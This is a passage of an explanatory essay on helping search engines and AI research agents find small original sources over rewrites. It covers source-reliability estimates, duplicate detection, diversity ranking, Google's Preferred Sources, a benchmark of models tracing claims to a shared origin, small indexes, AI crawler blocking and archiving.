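For a claimed cancer cure, the harm from a wrong page might be nine times the benefit of a right one, so the page should have at least a 90% chance of being right. For the time at which a lane flooded, the harm and benefit might be about equal, so a 50% chance would be enough. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose their weights for health, where caution makes sense, but the same weights would be too strict for a question about a culvert.

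It is also easier to notice when an engine cites a fake than when it leaves out a witness. A journalist or a rival candidate may complain about the fake, but users who see a plausible answer have no reason to object to the omission. A company that tunes its weights by counting complaints will therefore keep lowering the weight of unknown sites.

A system can't distinguish an unknown source from a poor one with a single trust score, but it can if it records both an estimate of each source's reliability and the uncertainty of that estimate. A standard statistical method starts by treating every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates as the source's claims are checked. After *a* claims have proved right and *b* wrong, the estimate is (*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 2), and the standard deviation measures the remaining uncertainty.

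| Source | Right / wrong | Estimated reliability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident's site, never checked | 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Site with a mixed record | 20 / 20 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Site that is usually wrong | 2 / 38 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Resident's site after four checks | 4 / 0 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The first two sources have the same estimate, but a system should treat them differently. Forty checks have shown that the second is right about half the time, so one more would change its estimate little. A few checks of the resident's site could change its estimate a lot, so checking is most useful there. The starting estimate need not be 0.50. If most new sites in a field are fakes, it should be lower, but still easy to change.

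An operator could exploit this by filling a new site with accurate facts copied from elsewhere and then adding one lie. To prevent that, the system would have to count only claims the site made independently, which again requires detecting copies. It would also need to recognise the same source over time, and a stable web address or a signed record of origin would help. Keeping a separate record for each subject would be fairer, since the resident may be reliable about Weir Lane and wrong about why the river rose.

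An answer can convey some of the uncertainty by attributing a claim to its source. "One resident reports that water came up through the culvert at 4:10" does less harm if it turns out to be wrong than the same time stated as fact, so the system can use a page that is less likely to be right. The software would have to supply that context, because models don't reliably add it themselves. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), a model's confidence didn't properly reflect how unreliable its evidence was. Li and Chen's system already puts a trust score beside each document the model reads. It could add the number of checks behind the score, or a note that the source has no record yet.

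Goldman suggests how such a record could grow even when nobody can judge a claim at first. Few people can predict an eclipse, but on the day anyone in the right place can see whether the prediction was correct. Local claims can often be checked later too. If the council sends a camera down the culvert in the spring and publishes what it finds, the resident's site could gain its first confirmed claim, provided the system has kept the account.

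## What would make small originals easier to find?

Search companies could make small originals easier to find by changing how they rank pages and which pages they index, and publishers could help by changing which crawlers they admit. Following references from one document to the next has the best evidence, and it finds more of the relevant papers in academic search. But web pages credit their sources much less reliably than papers do, and none of the tests described here measured whether readers reach small first-hand sources.

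### Grouping copies

Before an engine can group near-copies and show only one of them, as Google does, it has to recognise them. A standard way is to cut each page into overlapping runs of words, called shingles. The software then divides the number of shingles that both pages contain by the number that either contains:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The phrase "water came up through the culvert at ten past four" has eight three-word shingles. Changing "culvert" to "drain" alters three of them, so the two versions share five of eleven shingles, a score of 0.45. In a 300-word account, the same change would leave 295 of 301 shingles shared, a score of 0.98, and the engine would treat the pages as copies. But if someone replaces every third word, no three-word shingle survives and the score drops to zero, even if the meaning is the same. A language model can easily change that much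 and reorder the sentences too.

Comparing the pages' vectors would catch more rewrites, but it could also mistake an original for a duplicate. If a neighbour on Weir Lane published a separate account of the same night, its vector would be close to that of the Osierford resident's account, and the engine might hide one of the only two first-hand accounts.

The engine also has to choose which page represents the group. If it chooses the page with the most links, it will pick the local paper's report over the resident's account. Sites can put any date on a page, so an engine that chooses the earliest page, which seems fairer, may rely on when its crawler first saw each one. Crawlers return to popular sites more often, so the engine might find the paper's report within an hour and the resident's account after a week, which would make the report look like the original.

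### Making room for different pages

An engine can also limit repetition without deciding who copied whom. Maximal marginal relevance, a method from the late 1990s, fills the results one place at a time. For each place it picks the page *d* with the highest value of:

$$\lambda\,\text{rel}(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\text{sim}(d,s)$$

Here rel(*d*, *q*) is the page's relevance to the query, *S* is the set of pages already chosen, and sim(*d*, *s*) is the page's similarity to one of them. The constant *λ* sets how much relevance counts against novelty. Suppose *λ* is 0.7 and the engine has three pages about the flood. The most relevant takes first place, and the other two compete for second:

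| Page | Relevance | Similarity to first rewrite | Score for second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rewrite | 0.90 | – | Already chosen |
| Second rewrite | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Resident's account | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Ranking by relevance alone would put the resident's account third. This method moves it up to second because the second rewrite adds almost nothing to the first. But if the rewrites had kept the culvert and the time, the account's similarity to the first rewrite might be 0.90, which would give it a score of 0.29 and leave it third. The method helps an original mainly when the rewrites have dropped its details. It also raises pages that differ for bad reasons. A page about a flood in another town, with a relevance of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.10, would score 0.46 and rank above the resident's account.

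A more direct remedy is an exposure guarantee, which reserves a share of the visible places for small sources. An engine could meet a quota of one place in ten and still give small sites very little exposure by putting them in tenth place. Under the position weights used earlier to measure source bias, tenth place gets 6% of the exposure in a list of ten, while third place gets 11%. If many small sites are relevant, the engine can rotate the reserved place among them. Rotation would also let the engine collect clicks on pages that otherwise never appear.

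Guaranteeing small sites a place in search results would give some searchers worse results, so the guarantee needs a minimum standard of relevance. It also needs a definition of "small" that excludes content farms, which can set up as many small sites as they like. No large search engine is known to offer such a guarantee.

### Google's attempts to favour originals

In September 2019, Google announced a ranking change meant to keep significant original reporting prominent for longer. *Elevating original reporting in Search* explains that Google's news results had usually shown the latest and most comprehensive version of a story, which can bury the report that started it. Google also told its human raters to give the top rating to news reporting that reveals information nobody would otherwise have known.

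The resident's account of the culvert fits that description well. But under the guidelines, raters should also consider a publisher's reputation for original reporting, with awards such as the Pulitzer Prize as evidence, and a personal site has none. Gingras (2019), then Google's vice-president for news, announced the change and acknowledged that original reporting has no absolute definition.

Google's announcement included no figures on the change's effect. Good Morning America reported that David Chavern, who headed a trade group for 2,000 news publishers, welcomed the change but told ABC News that nobody knew what effect such changes had. The trade site State of Digital Publishing compared publishers' visibility in Google News between August and December 2019, but that comparison can't separate the effect of this change from that of everything else that changed in those months.

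In May 2026 Google extended a "Highly Cited" label to more results. According to Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content in AI Search*, the label marks articles that many other stories have cited, such as a report on a school board meeting. This could help local papers, but only if other publishers credit them. Twenty rewrites that cite nobody would not count toward a label for the Osierford paper, and the resident has been credited only once, without a link.

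### Letting readers choose

Google's Preferred Sources feature let people pick sites they wanted to see more often in Top Stories, a block of news links in search results. It launched in the United States and India in August 2025. By December, users had chosen nearly 90,000 different sources, from local blogs to global news outlets, according to Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*. In May 2026 the company extended the feature to AI Overviews and AI Mode, and by August the number of sources had passed 600,000, as Press Gazette reported. That figure counts each source once, however many people chose it, so it doesn't show how much attention small sites receive.

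The only measured effect comes from Google, which reports that people click through to a site twice as often on average after choosing it. Some of that increase may not come from the feature, because people are likely to choose a site when they are reading it more. A fair test would offer the feature to a random half of users and compare the two halves.

Publishers couldn't check for themselves whether Google's Preferred Sources feature benefited them. In Digiday's *Without transparency, publishers can’t tell if Google’s Preferred Sources feature benefits them*, six publishing executives complained about the lack of data, and a head of search at one news publisher had seen no meaningful traffic from the feature. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Email Tells You How Many Preferred Source Subscribers*, reports that Google has since begun emailing site owners the number of people who chose them, but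 this number doesn't measure visits.

On 1 December 2026, Google announced that it was combining Preferred Sources with the follow button in Discover, its feed of suggested articles. The combined feature, Favorites, applies to Top Stories, AI features and Discover, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Merges Preferred Sources & Discover Follows Into Favorites*. Google is also giving site owners new data on how their sites perform in its AI features, as Loew (2026) announced in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates*.

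Southern (2026) pointed out in an earlier article, *Preferred Sources & AI Mode Are Creating Filter Bubbles*, that these tools reward publishers readers already trust. Nobody can choose the resident's site before finding it. The feature could still help neighbours find the resident's account of the next flood, if they choose the site after reading the first one. The site's address also matters, because sites in subdirectories were still ineligible in August 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google Preferred Sources gains 255,000 selections since late May*. A blog with its own domain could therefore qualify, but not one in a folder on a hosting company's domain.

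### Following references back

A person who wants to find where a claim came from follows the links. Research agents, AI systems that run many searches and read the results before answering, could do the same.

Following references can help academic search find papers that keyword searches miss. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a system that repeatedly followed papers' reference lists found about ten times as large a share of the relevant papers as plain keyword search. The system also wrote better queries and reordered the results, so the gain didn't come from the references alone. *ScholarQuest* (2026) shows the steps separately in an example where an agent had to find eleven papers on a technique for summarising video. Its first four keyword searches found nine, and following references found the last two. Two other agents stopped at eight and seven.

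The gain can be much smaller. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) describes a system that writes surveys of scientific literature. When its developers removed the step that expands the set of citations, a combined score for citation accuracy and completeness fell by 3.10% in computer science and 2.72% in medicine, less than when they removed the reranker.

Academic custom requires papers to list their references, but an agent that started from one of the Osierford rewrites would find no reference to follow. The local newspaper's report names the resident but doesn't link to the account, so an agent that reached the report would have to search for the name. Adding a link may be the easiest improvement available to anyone involved. It would take the agent straight to the account, help Google's crawler find the page, and raise the page's PageRank.

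Agents also have to recognise when several pages share one origin. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models sets of five web pages that all repeated one claim about an invented subject. In 100 of these sets, every page ultimately relied on a single weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. Seven models presented the claim as established fact in 29% to 96% of cases. The other five did so in at most 5%, and still accepted most claims that independent records supported.

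Those five could have been reacting to the weak source's wording, so the researchers wrote 100 pairs of page sets in the same neutral style. The two sets in each pair differed only in which pages cited which. In one set the pages shared an origin, and in the other they had two independent origins.

| Model | Called the claim established, one shared origin | Called the claim established, two independent origins |
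|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| o3 | 12 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Only the first three of the twelve models responded strongly to the citations. None of the twelve is among the leading models of December 2026, so current agents may do better.

GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, still called the claim established in 22 of 30 cases when the researchers gave it a map of who cited whom. When they told it that the source was weak, it never did. A developer could therefore have one capable model trace the sources and pass its verdict to cheaper models that write the answers.

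That verdict needs more than two values. The experiment had no label for one real source that other pages repeat, which is the resident's situation. Jiao and colleagues added the number of independent sources to the record they released. With that number, an answer could report the culvert as one resident's observation, without dismissing it or presenting it as confirmed by twenty sites.

The test supplied all the pages and showed every citation, so it didn't measure whether agents can find an origin on the open web. Agents that do find the origin may still not credit it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of the agents' claims rested on search results they had retrieved but didn't cite.

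### Smaller indexes

A search engine with its own index can exclude the pages that crowd out small originals. Existing engines of this kind choose their pages in different ways.

- Marginalia, built by the Swedish programmer Viktor Lövgren, crawls the web itself and favours pages with plenty of text and few scripts or adverts.
- Kagi, a paid search engine, keeps a public list of personal sites called Small Web. People propose sites for the list, and Kagi shows recent posts from them and includes some in its search results.
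- Mojeek, a British engine, crawls the general web and doesn't specialise in small sites. Its rankings are independent of Google's and Bing's, so a site that does badly in both has another chance.
- The Open Web Index is a shared index built by European research and computing centres with EU funding. Other developers can use it to build search engines without having to crawl the web first.

These indexes are small. Mojeek's holds several billion pages, compared with hundreds of billions in Google's, and Kagi's list covered only several thousand sites when it launched in 2023. A small index helps the resident only if it includes the account, and it helps greatly if it also leaves out the rewrites. A shared index like the European one could matter more in the long run, because crawling is expensive and a developer who doesn't have to pay for it can afford to try a ranking for local history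 or rainfall records.

Any selection depends on someone's taste. Kagi's list grew out of a discussion of personal blogs on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so a programmer's notes on a home server had a better chance of inclusion than a parish clerk's flood log. Automatic rules also favor some pages over others. Marginalia's preference for text would count against a useful page with six photographs and a table of river levels. Publishing the rules and accepting nominations from a wider range of people would help, but someone still has to check whether each nominated site is a person's work.

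McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, suggest that search engines that depend less on AI may become more reliable. They mention a list of such engines that includes one for small producers such as bloggers. This forecast is plausible, but there is little evidence on how often these engines return a first-hand page when Google doesn't.

### Whether to admit AI crawlers

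Publishers risk losing clicks to AI answers if they admit AI crawlers, and losing citations if they block them. Most publishers block crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site each crawler may visit. Crawlers obey it voluntarily.

Reputable publishers block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) checked 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, for rules against 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Between September 2023 and May 2025, the share rose from 23% to nearly 60% for reputable sites and from 4.6% to 9.2% for misinformation sites.

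Misinformation sites made up about 17% of the working sites in the sample. In May 2025, about 53% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, compared with about 5% of the misinformation sites. By a rough calculation, if GPTBot obeyed all these blocks, misinformation sites would make up about 28% of the sites still open to it. This estimate counts sites, not pages, and AI companies can filter what they collect.

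The gap is also narrower for blocks that don't rely on a crawler's cooperation. Some servers refuse to send pages to any visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler. About a quarter of the sites in each group appeared to refuse Anthropic's ClaudeBot this way. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't check what the crawlers did, and the ratings cover mainly English-language sites.

Blocking one use of a page can apparently reduce its visibility in another. Google lets sites block Google-Extended, a crawler label that covers both training Gemini and using pages in Gemini's answers. Google says this doesn't affect search rankings or AI Overviews' access to the page. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and Nature, that Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews both used regularly but Gemini never cited. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended, so Google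 seems to have respected their choice.

Surprisingly, AI Overviews were also less likely than ordinary results to cite sites that block Google-Extended, even after the researchers accounted for each site's popularity and subject. The study doesn't show why. These publishers may be more likely to have paywalls, or may differ in some other way that affects AI Overviews, so removing the block might not bring the citations back.

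For a small site that wants readers, the safer choice is to admit crawlers that fetch pages for answers and block only those that collect training data, if the company uses separate crawlers for each. The resident earns nothing from visits, so admitting both kinds loses them little. The local paper has more to lose, but blocking crawlers from its own site doesn't keep them from reading rewrites of its stories elsewhere.

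Other companies are making this choice for publishers. McKay and Spina reported in August 2026 that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for at least 30% of the 10,000 biggest sites, would block AI crawlers by default on pages with advertising from 15 September. They expected up to 30% of top sites to disappear from AI Overviews as a result. The 30% figure is an upper limit because many pages carry no advertising and site owners can change the default. The default would cover the Osierford paper's reports if the paper uses Cloudflare and carries adverts, but it would not cover the resident's page.

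### Payment

Grossman and colleagues call for arrangements that pay publishers for access, such as negotiated licences, a fee for each crawl, or a share of revenue. Negotiated licences mostly suit large publishers, but crawl fees and standard licences are open to smaller sites in principle. Cloudflare has offered a system in which a site sets a price for each page request and Cloudflare collects the money. A standard called Really Simple Licensing lets a site publish terms that crawlers can read, and a collective negotiates for the publishers that join.

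Crawling fees would probably earn small publishers little. At one cent a request, with ten requests per page each month, the resident's forty posts would earn $4 a month. A local paper with 5,000 reports online would earn $500, which wouldn't pay a reporter. If a crawler's owner refuses to pay, the fee also blocks the crawler from the original, while the rewrites remain free. McKay and Spina conclude that paying to crawl hasn't caught on. A fee would help originals more if AI companies also had to pay for rewritten versions, or traced each one to its source and paid the original publisher.

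### Pages that disappear

Even a well-ranked original is lost if its owner stops paying for the site. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. At that rate, the resident's page would have a 62% chance of lasting a decade. If each of the twenty rewrites had the same chance independently, at least one would almost certainly survive. Sites with the same owner can vanish together, and content farms may close sooner than personal sites, but the rewrites can still easily outlast the page where the fact was first recorded.

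The Internet Archive's saved copies can outlast a site, but they do less to keep a page findable. Its Wayback Machine looks up pages mainly by address and can't search the full text of everything it holds, so a reader who knows only that Weir Lane flooded has little to search with. Links from other sites solve part of the problem. Software on Wikipedia replaces dead links in references with links to archived copies, and since 2024 Google has linked to the Wayback Machine from its panel of information about a search result.

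Blocking AI crawlers can make the losses worse. In May 2025, 48% of the reputable news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied blocked Common Crawl's crawler, because AI companies train on its collection. Common Crawl is also an archive, so its copies of those sites will have gaps. A publisher that wants to keep out AI companies but keep its history available has to explicitly allow at least one archive or deposit copies with a library.

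The Osierford paper could protect the resident's account by saving a copy in the Internet Archive on the day it publishes its report, then linking to both the live page and the saved one. If the resident's site closes, anyone who finds the report can still read the saved copy.
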